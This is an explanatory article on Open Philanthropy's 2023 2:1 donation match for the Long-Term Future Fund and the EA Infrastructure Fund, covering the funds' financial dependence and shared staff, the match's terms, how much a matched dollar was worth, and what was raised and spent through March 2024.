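# Open Philanthropy's 2023 donation match for the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund

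## The two funds and their reliance on Open Philanthropy before August 2023

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, stopped making fixed grants to two much smaller grantmakers, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF). Instead, as EA Funds announced on 2 August, it would add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave, for six months and up to $3.5 million per fund. EA Funds is the organisation that ran both. It collects donations, largely from supporters of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and passes them on to projects that its managers pick. The LTFF was a major funder of individual AI safety researchers, so its finances mattered to that field. The match came nine months after the collapse of the cryptocurrency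 exchange FTX, which had taken a very large donor out of the same causes, and both sides wanted the funds to lean less on Open Philanthropy. (Open Philanthropy has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025.)

### How the funds worked

EA Funds began in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism and separated from it in 2020, though both stayed under the same parent charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. It ran four funds, two of which covered animal welfare and global health. The LTFF made grants to reduce catastrophic risks, above all from advanced AI and pandemics. The EAIF funded community groups, podcasts, research and services that support effective altruism. In a fundraising appeal (Linch, 2023), LTFF manager Linchuan Zhang, whose forum name is Linch, and EA Funds head Caleb Parikh reported that the LTFF paid out $12 million in 2022 and the EAIF $13 million, out of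 roughly $35 million across all four funds.

Those totals are rough. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) elsewhere gave its 2022 figure as about 250 grants worth about $10 million. In the fund's payout report, *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted $12.16 million paid out over the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023, which is hard to reconcile with $12 million in 2022 alone. The $12 million figure may include grants approved in 2021 and paid in 2022.

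Anyone could apply at any time for almost anything within a fund's purpose. Linch and Parikh counted more than 300 grants of under $300,000 in 2022, and knew of no other EA funder that made as many of that size. Rolling applications were fairly new at the LTFF. Asya Bergal, who became its chair in February 2021, introduced them to replace three fixed rounds a year. Her *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) reports that the fund went from 211 applications and 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 to 878 applications and 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023.

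Each fund had only around five managers at a time, most of whom had day jobs doing research or running organisations. Parikh was the only full-time employee. Linch and Parikh presented the part-time model as a strength, arguing that people who work on a problem all week should be better at spotting good projects in it. Bergal was much less happy with this model. LTFF managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week, with no line manager to hold them to deadlines, and she thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

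The LTFF paid both to train new AI safety researchers and to support some of them afterwards. In June 2022 it gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with established mentors. The programme had seven mentors at the time and fifteen by the following year. Parikh explains in the payout report that junior researchers had very few other ways to try the work, beyond informal arrangements that sometimes started with a cold email. Several people went straight from SERI MATS to LTFF stipends to continue their work. Bergal and colleagues list three such stipends, of $50,000, $40,000 and $100,000, in September and October 2022 alone.

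The programme, now called MATS, has since become a standard route into the field. In a recruitment notice, MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Because the notice is promotional, the quote is weaker evidence of the programme's effect. Hobbhahn himself received two LTFF grants in 2022, for $30,103 and $50,000.

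A year before the SERI MATS grant, the LTFF had put up to $200,000 into a new AI safety lab that David Krueger was setting up at the University of Cambridge. Adam Gleave justified the grant in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) grant report. He argued that only one academic lab in the world, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had a critical mass of people doing technical safety work, and that students who cared about the subject often ended up in labs that worked on something else. Gleave also checked the hardware and found about two graphics processors per student. He thought the grant "(barely)" cleared the bar on its short-term effects alone. The LTFF expected to recover up to $120,000 if the Survival and Flourishing Fund also decided to support Krueger.

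LTFF managers could recommend grants for research they doubted. Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of work by the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, though he disagreed "pretty strongly" with Turner's direction. Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected from an approach he thought fruitless, and Habryka considered it especially important to reward work that showed him to be partly wrong. A more conventional committee would probably have rejected that argument. It is unclear how much of this work would have happened without the LTFF. Linch and Parikh themselves thought there was a fairly high probability that any given grant in their list of highlights would have been funded elsewhere in some form.

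### Open Philanthropy's money

The EAIF's reliance on Open Philanthropy goes back to 2021, when its grantmaking outgrew its donations. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) expected the fund to grant more than $5 million that year, over 2.7 times the 2020 total. Donations from January to November came to $1.4 million, down from $1.7 million in the same months of 2020. The managers thought only large donors could fill the resulting gap of more than $3 million a year. By then they had $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and $699,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn.

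They also adopted a rule that, by default, the EAIF would not fund an organisation that already had an Open Philanthropy grant and planned to ask for another, because an additional grant from the EAIF could push the total above what Open Philanthropy had deliberately chosen to give. Open Philanthropy's decisions were therefore affecting who could get money from the EAIF even before its largest grants had arrived.

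Those awards came from February 2022 onwards. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022), a grant record from the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, lists $7.783 million over two years for the two funds to regrant to recipients of their choice. Open Philanthropy then gave $4.929 million to the EAIF alone. It awarded another $3.15 million in February 2023, of which $150,000 was for operating expenses, according to Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) records the last award before the match, $3.37 million in May 2023 for regranting and operations. The four awards total $19.2 million.

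Linch and Parikh put Open Philanthropy's share of the funds' 2022 income at 40% for the LTFF and 84% for the EAIF. Bergal and colleagues gave the LTFF figure as about 45%, which is still far below the EAIF's. Losing Open Philanthropy would have badly hurt the LTFF, but the fund had other substantial backers. The EAIF was, financially, close to being a regranting arm of Open Philanthropy that also received some public donations.

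Open Philanthropy also covered the whole operations budget in the year before the match. Parikh, replying to comments on the EA Funds (2023) announcement, put operating costs at around $700,000 a year for all four funds. That was about 2% of what EA Funds paid out, and much of it went to the parent charity for legal work, technology and payment processing. Because Open Philanthropy covered these costs, EA Funds could pass on every dollar of a public donation to grantees.

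### Shared staff

Open Philanthropy employees also chaired both funds. Bergal joined the LTFF in June 2020, became its chair in February 2021 and started work at Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel joined the EAIF in March 2021, became its chair in the middle of that year and moved to Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Both continued to chair their funds as volunteers. At Open Philanthropy, both reported to Claire Zabel and worked on the team for growing the longtermist part of the EA community (longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future).

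Zabel also sat on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation's UK charity, the legal parent of EA Funds. As a board member, she met Parikh regularly throughout his tenure to hear updates and advise on anything from day-to-day problems to overall strategy. So the head of EA Funds was taking advice from a senior employee of his largest institutional donor, who was also the boss of the people chairing the two funds.

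By 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications to the LTFF, and Bergal, the fund's chair, then reviewed them. She also assigned applications and tracked deadlines, and she called herself a bottleneck on funding decisions. An Open Philanthropy employee was therefore involved in most of the LTFF's work, even though the two organisations were formally separate.

There is some testimony that this reliance influenced the funds' judgement, though more through deference than through instructions. Parikh described several conversations with fund managers who thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either he or the Open Philanthropy official evaluating EA Funds considered necessary. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, wrote in a comment on Bergal's reflections that managers were short of time and more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's assessment when new organisations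 asked for substantial budgets. In the EAIF payout report *June 2023*, finished after the match had begun, Barnes and Zhang (2023) still defined the "impactful" grants the fund was missing out on as those above Open Philanthropy's bar for community-building projects.

The LTFF also influenced Open Philanthropy. Bergal said her time at the fund led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to move faster on grants and to look into some areas sooner. Through the open application form, she also found projects that she might not otherwise have come across.

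Parikh thought readers of the announcement should also keep in mind that most of the LTFF's money had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy, which is true on either estimate of its share. (He made no such claim for the EAIF.) He added that Open Philanthropy as an organisation could see little of what EA Funds did, even if Bergal and Daniel personally saw a lot, and that its grants came with minimal restrictions. The last point is fair, since nobody at Open Philanthropy was handing over a list of approved recipients. But Open Philanthropy topped up its two-year award of February 2022 with new money in February 2023 and again three months later, and managers who expect to ask for more that soon have a reason to care what the donor thinks of their choices, even if the donor never comments on them.

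### After FTX

For most of 2022, the field had a second major funder, the FTX Future Fund, which launched that February with money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. According to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, it planned to distribute at least $100 million and as much as $1 billion within the year. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned on the 10th, as Reynolds (2022) reported the next day in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed to.

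For the LTFF, this meant less money in the field and more applications, which rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. Each decision also became harder, Bergal wrote, because rejected applicants now had fewer other places to seek funding. At the end of 2022, the LTFF raised its funding bar, the minimum expected value at which it approves a grant. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the new bar, assuming that managers had scored applications consistently over time. Even with the higher bar, the fund spent an average of about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve, enough for roughly one more month. The managers then put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the bar.

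The EAIF's grantmaking slowed more sharply. Barnes and Zhang report 264 recommended grants worth $11.27 million in 2022, and 83 worth $2.08 million from January to 5 June 2023. The monthly dollar total fell by more than half, and the average grant fell from about $43,000 to $25,000. Some of the drop may be due to timing, since 34 applications were still awaiting a decision, but approving them all at anything near the usual grant size would not have closed the gap.

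Public donations were not going to make up the difference. Based on the months before August 2023, Parikh expected about $120,000 a month for the LTFF and $67,000 for the EAIF. He attributed part of the decline to a poor year for cryptocurrencies and technology shares, which left many of the funds' donors with less to give, and admitted that he had spent relatively little time looking after donors. In the later appeal, he and Linch gave more weight to the collapse of FTX, which had left other longtermist organisations with funding gaps and competing for the same donors.

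The two of them said these were guesses, and the guesses do not explain why donations to the EAIF were already falling in 2021, when technology shares and cryptocurrencies were booming and the FTX Future Fund did not yet exist. In that year's payout report, Daniel and colleagues told donors that they expected large funders to meet the EAIF's needs, and suggested that anyone worried about merely displacing Open Philanthropy's money might want to wait before giving. Some donors may have followed that suggestion.

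## The August 2023 offer: its terms, its purpose and the value of a matched dollar

Since 2021, donors to the EAIF had had some reason to think that large funders would cover any shortfall in their donations. But under the offer of 2 August 2023, Open Philanthropy would contribute only if donors gave too.

### The terms

The 2:1 match would run for six months from the announcement, until about the end of January 2024. Donors had to give a fund $1.75 million for it to receive the full $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy could pay at most $7 million across both funds, but Parikh expected donors to give only about $720,000 to the LTFF and $400,000 to the EAIF over the six months if nothing changed, and matching those gifts would cost about $2.2 million. His projections applied the match to money he was expecting anyway, so a gift did not have to be new to qualify.

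The funds also had to keep operating broadly as before. EA Funds mentioned "several conditions" on this point but did not list them. It expected to meet them and promised to tell donors if that changed. A fund could still do something outside the conditions, but Open Philanthropy would not match donations for it by default. This requirement was in tension with the purpose of the match, because Parikh wanted the freedom to try things that Open Philanthropy thought less promising.

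Open Philanthropy did not promise to renew the match but might offer another, "plausibly at a lower match rate", because by then the funds would have had more time to find other backers.

Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from the largest donors. It excluded anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, and anyone who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field of effective altruism, longtermism and reducing existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential). The funds could still accept these donors' money. Zabel's reason was that matching it could make the funds "more dependent on current major donors", the opposite of what Open Philanthropy wanted.

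The $5 million limit was loose, since one person could have used up both matches by giving $1.75 million to each fund, or $3.5 million in all. The $20 million limit mattered more, because it stopped another very large funder from using the match to take Open Philanthropy's place.

### What each side wanted

Open Philanthropy staff approached Parikh earlier in 2023 with steps for separating the two organisations, some of which concerned people rather than money. Daniel would step down as chair of the EAIF on the day of the announcement, and Bergal as chair of the LTFF in October. Parikh would stop meeting Zabel and talk instead to a board member of Effective Ventures who did not work at Open Philanthropy. He also thought EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy in future, though he added in a footnote that this was not a strong commitment.

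Parikh expected to struggle to replace the chairs. Few people in the field get practice at grantmaking, good candidates have other valuable things to do, and some might worry that a job so closely tied to effective altruism would limit their careers. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, Zhang warned that without a good successor to Bergal the LTFF would be "relatively directionless".

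What did Parikh hope to get in return? He wanted more variety of perspectives among funders, and small projects that did not all rely on one of them. He thought people would be readier to disagree with Open Philanthropy if it did not stand behind every likely source of their next grant. He also wanted his own managers to feel less beholden to it. And he wanted to reduce the risk that either organisation's actions would hurt the other, a concern that Open Philanthropy shared. Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, the fundraising appeal of 29 August, reported that it wanted fewer entanglements partly to protect its reputation. (Parikh's forum name is calebp.)

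Zabel, who wrote Open Philanthropy's part of the announcement, was more concerned with who evaluated the funds. She wanted them to depend less on Open Philanthropy's opinion, and to have time to win other supporters while they kept paying for strong applicants. The match, of up to $7 million, would amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and thought them worth supporting. She wrote that donors should not necessarily take it as a strong endorsement, "especially going forwards". In Open Philanthropy's experience, the funds had reasonable processes and had often supported valuable-looking projects that it had not come across itself, but it also wanted to conserve its money for the projects that seemed best to it.

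Michael St Jules, commenting on the August appeal, suggested a less flattering explanation. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants so far that about half of its earlier ones would no longer have passed. He guessed that the two funds might no longer pass either, and that the match might be a last large exit grant, like the one Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its criminal justice reform work. He also guessed that Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose grants itself, and it would now have more of Bergal's and Daniel's time to do so. Zabel's remark about conserving money fits these guesses fairly well. Her praise for the funds' ability to find unfamiliar projects fits them less well, though a donor can find a grantmaker useful and still not want to supply most of its budget.

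Some readers doubted that the separation went far enough. Jeroen Willems welcomed the change but thought it "really important" that nobody work for both organisations at once. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, replied under the EA Funds announcement that the new policy covered only the chairs. Open Philanthropy employees could still be ordinary fund managers, though presumably only a minority of managers would be. Replacing the chairs dealt with the most serious overlap, at least at the LTFF, where Bergal had been reviewing most decisions, but it did not address deference among the remaining managers.

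Another commenter asked how EA Funds would increase the variety of perspectives, the first benefit on Parikh's list. Parikh answered that he did not think there were explicit plans to do so. The fund managers would look for the grants they judged most cost-effective, which would sometimes lead them to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and they already disagreed among themselves about which approaches to AI alignment were promising. The commenter replied that putting variety at the top of the list was then a little misleading. Parikh conceded the point, said he had misread the question, and deleted the line about having no plans.

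The August appeal is more modest. Linch and calebp expected somewhat fewer mistakes that two funders share because one has followed the other, rather than "substantive world view shifts" in the funds' grantmaking. That seems a reasonable aim, and it does not require the funds to hold unusual opinions. They also planned a new programme to seek out information security projects, with the first money to come from Open Philanthropy.

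### How much the funds needed

EA Funds used "funding gap" to mean the difference between what a fund could spend on grants above its bar and what it expected to receive. In the 2 August announcement, Parikh estimated that the LTFF could spend $1 million a month. Donations of $120,000 a month would become $360,000 with the match, leaving a gap of $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over six months. Open Philanthropy would add two dollars to each further dollar donated, so he divided the gap by three and arrived at $1.27 million in extra donations needed. He thought the EAIF could spend $800,000 a month, and the same method gave a gap of $3.6 million, which would require $1.2 million in extra donations.

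This method did not account for the cap. With $0.72 million in expected donations and $1.27 million extra, donors would give the LTFF $1.99 million, but Open Philanthropy would stop matching at $1.75 million. It would pay $3.5 million rather than the $3.98 million the method assumed. The fund would receive $5.49 million in total, about $0.5 million short of the $6 million it wanted. Donors would have had to give $2.5 million for the fund to reach that target. The EAIF did not have this problem, since its $1.6 million in donations would have stayed below the cap.

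In their appeal four weeks later, Zhang and Parikh allowed for the cap and added an amount for running costs, which Open Philanthropy had been paying. When a reader of the first announcement asked who would pay these costs now, Parikh was not sure. The appeal included a proposal that donors to each fund contribute $200,000 towards them over the six months. Zhang and Parikh thought this might cut the share of public donations reaching grantees from 100% to between 94% and 97%, but they had not yet decided on the change.

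| Six-month plan in the August appeal | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Grants above the bar | $6.0M | $4.8M |
| Running costs | $0.2M | $0.2M |
| **Total wanted** | **$6.2M** | **$5.0M** |
| Donations expected anyway | $0.7M | $0.4M |
| Further donations sought | $2.0M | $1.3M |
| Open Philanthropy's match | $3.5M | $3.3M |

The LTFF therefore wanted $2.7 million from donors, and the EAIF wanted $1.7 million. Nearly $1 million of the LTFF's target would go unmatched. On Manifund, Zhang described that last million as desirable but "not critical".

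If everything went to plan, Open Philanthropy would supply about two-thirds of the EAIF's income for the period, down from 84% in 2022, and 56% of the LTFF's, up from 40%. The LTFF would therefore rely more on Open Philanthropy's money. The match could make it more independent only in the sense that other people's donations, rather than Open Philanthropy's opinion of the fund, would now determine the size of Open Philanthropy's contribution.

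The targets were also less precise than the arithmetic suggests. The LTFF's target of $1 million a month was at least close to what it had been spending that spring, and it followed from a funding bar that Bergal had estimated by looking at funding gaps across the field. But the EAIF's target of $800,000 a month was about double its rate of grantmaking in the first five months of 2023. To work out how much independent money the fund needed, its managers had estimated how much of its past spending would clear Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. They had received only brief input from Open Philanthropy and had not checked whether it agreed with the estimate.

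Robert Van Buskirk, a volunteer organiser, suggested that the funds could make do with less by offering good applicants a third of their budget instead of a rejection. Parikh replied that many applicants already listed several budgets and that the funds did adjust them. But he did not want people to accept deals they would rather refuse because they felt unable to say no to a grantmaker. He also estimated that EA Funds spent something like 100 times as long evaluating grants as raising money, and thought it should probably spend more time on fundraising, which the match all but required.

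### What a matched dollar was worth

Fixed grants had created a problem for people who gave to the funds because they wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy. Linch and calebp explained that an extra $1 from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to grant $1 less and spend that dollar on its other projects. The fund would end up with no more money, and the donor would in effect have given to Open Philanthropy's other work. People call such a donation fungible.

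The match tied the two contributions together, so that a donor's gift raised Open Philanthropy's payment instead of lowering it. A fixed exit grant could also have prevented gifts from lowering the payment, if donors believed the amount really was fixed, and it would have been simpler for them to reason about. But it would not have given EA Funds the same incentive to find other donors. The match also had the advantage of settling in advance how the two sides would share the cost.

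Under the 2:1 match, a fund received three dollars for every dollar donated. When Anton Makiievskyi wrote on Manifund that he would keep giving while the match lasted because it was "too good of a deal", Zhang urged some caution. Zhang was reasonably confident that the match was real for the LTFF, meaning that Open Philanthropy would not otherwise give it the money. But the money would come from Open Philanthropy's budget for longtermist grants, not from Moskovitz's personal spending, so the good it did at the fund came at the expense of whatever it would have done elsewhere in that budget. Zabel had said much the same in the announcement.

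Neither of them published a formula, but one follows from what they said. Let *v* be the good that an extra dollar does at the fund, and *w* the good that an extra dollar does among Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants. A donor gives $1. The fund gains $3, which does 3*v* of good, and the other grants lose $2, which would have done 2*w*. The gift is therefore worth

3*v* − 2*w*, or equivalently *v* + 2(*v* − *w*).

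The second form is easier to interpret. The donor's own dollar produces *v* of value, as it would without a match. The match moves two more dollars from one use to another, which helps only if *v* is greater than *w*.

| Good done by a dollar at Open Philanthropy's other grants | Value of a matched dollar |
|---|---|
| None (*w* = 0) | 3*v* |
| A tenth as much as at the fund (*w* = 0.1*v*) | 2.8*v* |
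| Half as much (*w* = 0.5*v*) | 2*v* |
| 90% as much (*w* = 0.9*v*) | 1.2*v* |
| The same (*w* = *v*) | *v* |
| Half as much again (*w* = 1.5*v*) | 0 |

The 10% and 90% rows agree with two examples Zhang gave in the comments on the August appeal. A donor should believe that the match triples the value of a donation only if they think Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants are worthless, and should ignore the match if they think those grants are as good as the fund's. At *w* = 1.5*v* the gift does no net good, because the $2 taken from the other grants would have done as much good as the $3 that reaches the fund. If *w* is higher than that, the gift does net harm.

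Linch and calebp's best guess was that the funds' past grants were similar in quality to Open Philanthropy's grants in AI safety and community building, judged by what a grantmaker could know in advance. They called this a loose statement. Taken at face value, it puts donors in the row where *w* is close to *v* and the match adds almost nothing.

The case for a higher *v* rests on the shortage of money in August 2023, when the LTFF was putting off grants it would normally have made. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, about $430,000 from donors plus the match, would go to some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many of the applications came from recent SERI MATS participants. But he was unsure about the value of anything beyond roughly $2 million. If he was right, a high multiplier is much easier to justify for the first few hundred thousand dollars from donors than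 for the rest.

Parikh cited the match itself as evidence that Open Philanthropy rated the funds above its other options. This is weak evidence, because a matching funder can accept a slightly worse use of its own money in order to attract someone else's. Suppose Open Philanthropy thought its own grants were 20% better, so that *w* = 1.2*v*. A matched dollar would still do 0.6*v* of good, and Open Philanthropy would be right to offer the match if it expected that the donor would otherwise do less good than that with the dollar.

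The formula also assumes that a donor's gift releases another $2, which depends on what everyone else gives. Zhang and Parikh were asking LTFF donors for $2.7 million, and Open Philanthropy would match only the first $1.75 million. If the appeal succeeded, Open Philanthropy would give the LTFF the full $3.5 million whether or not any particular small donor gave. That donor's dollar would then be worth *v*, even if it arrived early and was nominally matched. It would be worth the full 3*v* − 2*w* only if the fund would otherwise miss the cap. The EAIF's donors had more reason to rely on the formula, since that fund's whole target was just under the cap.

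Parikh's estimates of urgency show how easily a fund's interests can be substituted for the donor's. Asked how soon the money had to arrive, he guessed that $100 now was as useful as $140 in three months or about $350 in six months, after the match had ended. Most of the increase to $350 comes from the match, which turns $100 into $300. Jeff Kaufman, who often writes about charitable giving, asked whether "useful" meant useful to the funds or to the world. Parikh had already told another commenter that he meant the funds, and that he did not have a great sense of what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money.

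A year later Kaufman (2024), in *FarmKind's Illusory Offer*, argued for a general norm against donation matching in effective altruism, because it raises money by misleading donors about their impact. His target was a fundraising platform for animal charities, but his test works for any match. It compares where the money goes with where it would have gone anyway. In his example, a matcher has $30 that will go to the matcher's favourite charity by default. You can direct half of it to your own favourite if you also give $75 to each charity. Your charity ends up with $90, but the matcher's gets $60 more than it would have had without you, so you have not really moved any of the matcher's money to your charity.

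Open Philanthropy's match does better on this test. As long as donations were not going to reach the cap, each $1 a donor gave moved $2 to the fund from other longtermist grants. Zabel had explained in the announcement where that $2 would come from. The August appeal linked to her explanation, but its own text said that donors' gifts had become less fungible and that Open Philanthropy would add $2 to each $1. A donor who read only the appeal could easily have concluded that each dollar would do three dollars' worth of good.

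## What was raised and spent, August 2023 to March 2024

Donors responded quickly. On 13 September, fifteen days after the appeal, Linch reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million and the EAIF about $500,000, counting only money in the bank and "extremely credible" promises. Each fund had already passed the sum that Parikh expected it to collect in six months without a campaign. With the match, the LTFF could spend about $550,000 a month and the EAIF about $250,000. Both amounts were well below the funds' targets, but Linch no longer thought either fund was very short of money for the next six months.

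Linch had guessed that an ordinary end-of-year appeal would raise $1 million to $2 million, but he would have preferred $10,000 immediately to $20,000 in December. Tyler Maule, commenting on the appeal by Linch and calebp, thought a fund expecting that much in donations could reasonably borrow about $300,000 against them. He also offered to donate to the LTFF immediately if EA Funds would give 120% of the amount to its Animal Welfare Fund in December, though he admitted that claiming the match on such a donation would seem to abuse the match. Linch kept the offer as a fallback in case the LTFF was still badly short of money on 20 September, but by 13 September it no longer was.

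The LTFF missed out on a larger gift because a LessWrong commenter called sapphire worried that AI safety was really a front for advancing AI capabilities. Sapphire would otherwise have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day, which with the match would have given the LTFF about as much as it wanted to spend in a month. Several managers replied to the comment. In the LTFF's next payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) summed up the replies by writing that the managers could offer no strong assurances that their grants would not do net harm.

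Some of the money came through Manifund, where regrantors each have a budget to give to projects they like. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and former LTFF manager, committed the rest of his budget to the fund, apart from a reserve for really good opportunities. The LTFF's grants had consistently impressed him, and he thought it was uniquely in need of money, though he also thought the gift somewhat defeated the purpose of regranting by sending the money to an existing grantmaker. Zhang asked regrantors not to give if they had received LTFF money in the past year or were likely to apply in the next. This guarded against people giving to win the fund's goodwill, but it also excluded some of those who knew the fund best.

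The two campaigns diverged after September. The LTFF raised another $650,000 or so in fourteen weeks, and on 21 December Linch announced that donors had filled its match, six weeks before the deadline. By then the EAIF had earned only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match, which means donors had given about $650,000, $150,000 more than in September. That is roughly $46,000 a month, less than the $67,000 that Parikh had expected without a campaign. Part of the shortfall may be due to regular donors having given earlier than usual, as Linch suspected in September.

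Linch suggested that donors who were fairly indifferent between the funds might now prefer the EAIF. On 12 January, *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* (Barnes, Linch and calebp, 2024) put the EAIF's unused matching money at about $2 million and gave the deadline as 2 February. The EAIF's payout report, *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), gave the final count as about $1.2 million in individual donations since 31 August, of which Open Philanthropy matched about $1 million, for a total of $3.2 million.

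| Donations, before matching | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Expected over six months without a campaign | $0.72M | $0.40M |
| 13 September, including firm promises | $1.1M | $0.5M |
| 21 December | $1.75M (cap reached) | $0.65M |
| 12 January | | $0.75M |
| Final matched total | $1.75M | about $1.0M |

About a third of the EAIF's matched donations therefore seem to have arrived in the last six weeks. Year-end giving, the deadline and the end of the LTFF's match could each have contributed, and some gifts may have been added to the running total late. The $0.2 million that Open Philanthropy did not match may have come after the deadline, since the payout report's total covers nine months.

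Open Philanthropy's match came to about $5.5 million of a possible $7 million across both funds. The EAIF missed out on the other $1.5 million because its donations fell about $750,000 short of the amount needed for the full match.

### Why the EAIF fell short

EA Funds did not explain in either payout report why the two funds' results differed. They differed partly because the EAIF had a smaller donor base but the same cap. The EAIF's matched donations were about 2.5 times what Parikh had expected by default, while the LTFF hit its cap at 2.4 times its own expected default. The EAIF's campaign was therefore not a failure by the fund's past standards, although the LTFF reached a similar multiple faster and may have raised much more afterwards.

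The EAIF was also harder to judge. In August, LTFF donors already had a list of the kinds of grants their money would fund at different funding levels. *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* (Linch 2023) gave EAIF donors the equivalent only on 12 October. Its invented but realistic examples included $12,000 for a national coordinator in Colombia at the $1 million level, and $170,000 for someone to launch a website and fundraising for global health charities in Singapore at the $5 million level. The post was honest in ways unlikely to win over a doubtful donor. Linch admitted that the conceptual grounding of EAIF grants was "a bit worse" than that of LTFF grants, that he knew the fund less well, and that he expected more changes of staff and direction there.

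*EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (Linch, calebp and Barnes, 2023), published in December, came closest to a diagnosis. It is based on a memo by Parikh, who thought the fund's purpose had been so unclear that even he found it hard to assess its performance. Donors had the same difficulty, and moving away from Open Philanthropy made it worse because small donors have less time to evaluate a fund than a large institution does. Parikh proposed that the fund concentrate on projects that serve effective altruism as a whole, such as research comparing causes, and leave work on any single cause to other funders.

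Commenters liked the plan, but it gave them a reason to wait before donating. The trial was to start in the second quarter of 2024, after the match had ended. One commenter, Joey, expected many donors to want to see a round or two of the new grants first. Sjir Hoeijmakers said the new scope would make him seriously consider becoming a donor in the new year. The EAIF also had no permanent chair, and EA Funds planned to fill the LTFF's vacancy first. These are plausible reasons for the shortfall, but nobody seems to have asked non-donors why they did not give.

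### Open Philanthropy's share of the money

Open Philanthropy supplied $3.5 million, or two-thirds, of the $5.25 million raised for the LTFF under the match, compared with 40% to 45% of the fund's income in 2022. It supplied about $2 million, or 63%, of the $3.2 million raised for the EAIF, compared with 84% in 2022. On these figures, the LTFF had become slightly more dependent on Open Philanthropy than the EAIF was.

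Unmatched gifts would lower Open Philanthropy's share for the LTFF. Zhang and colleagues give no total for these gifts in the LTFF's payout report, but it would have taken about $2.5 million of them to bring the share back down to 45%.

In December 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to EA Funds totalling $5,026,513. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both described them as support for operating expenses and for regranting through the two funds, without mentioning the match or giving separate amounts for each purpose. The funds had earned about $4.8 million in matching by 21 December, so the grants may well have been how Open Philanthropy paid most of it. That is a guess based on their size and date, and Open Philanthropy would have needed to make another payment to match the later EAIF donations. If some of the regranting money came on top of the match, the funds were more dependent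 on Open Philanthropy than the shares above suggest.

The grants do show that Open Philanthropy was still paying at least some of EA Funds' running costs.

### Spending against the targets

From May 2023 to March 2024 the LTFF recommended $6.29 million in grants and paid out $5.36 million. The recommendations averaged about $570,000 a month, a little over half the target. Still, the match eased the shortage. The managers had raised the funding bar several times to save cash, and it peaked around September 2023. By the time of the payout report it had returned to about its early-2023 level, which the managers attributed to the increase in funding. Linch thought the fund would now narrowly accept grants like those on an earlier list of hypothetical narrow rejections.

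During this period, the LTFF gave Logan Smith a $40,000 stipend for six months. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding human-interpretable patterns inside a language model. This work, together with similar work at the AI company Anthropic, seemed to Linch to be among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field strongly objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Linch found the objection plausible but lacked the expertise to settle it. The LTFF has since become stricter about grants for this kind of research because other funders and employers are now more interested in it.

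Robert Miles received $121,575 for a year of outreach, including his YouTube videos on AI safety. The videos typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views, but he had made no new ones for a year before releasing a long one shortly before the report. Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering the field, received $99,330. One manager strongly supported the grant, while two others who had looked at it closely were not convinced that it met the bar. It passed a vote, consistent with the fund's tendency to favor projects that one manager loves and the rest feel neutral about. If Parikh wanted more variety in funding, that tendency probably helped more than the match did. The managers did not say which donations paid for which grants, and the period began three months before the match.

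The EAIF's spending was much further from its target. Between 16 June 2023 and the end of March 2024, it recommended $1.70 million in grants and paid out $1.39 million.

| | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 11 months | 9.5 months |
| Recommended per month | $572,000 | $179,000 |
| Target per month | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Applications counted | 825 | 266 |
| Approved | 159 (19%) | 49 (18%) |
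| Average approved grant | $39,600 | $34,700 |
| Approvals needed to meet the target at that average | 278 (34%) | 219 (82%) |

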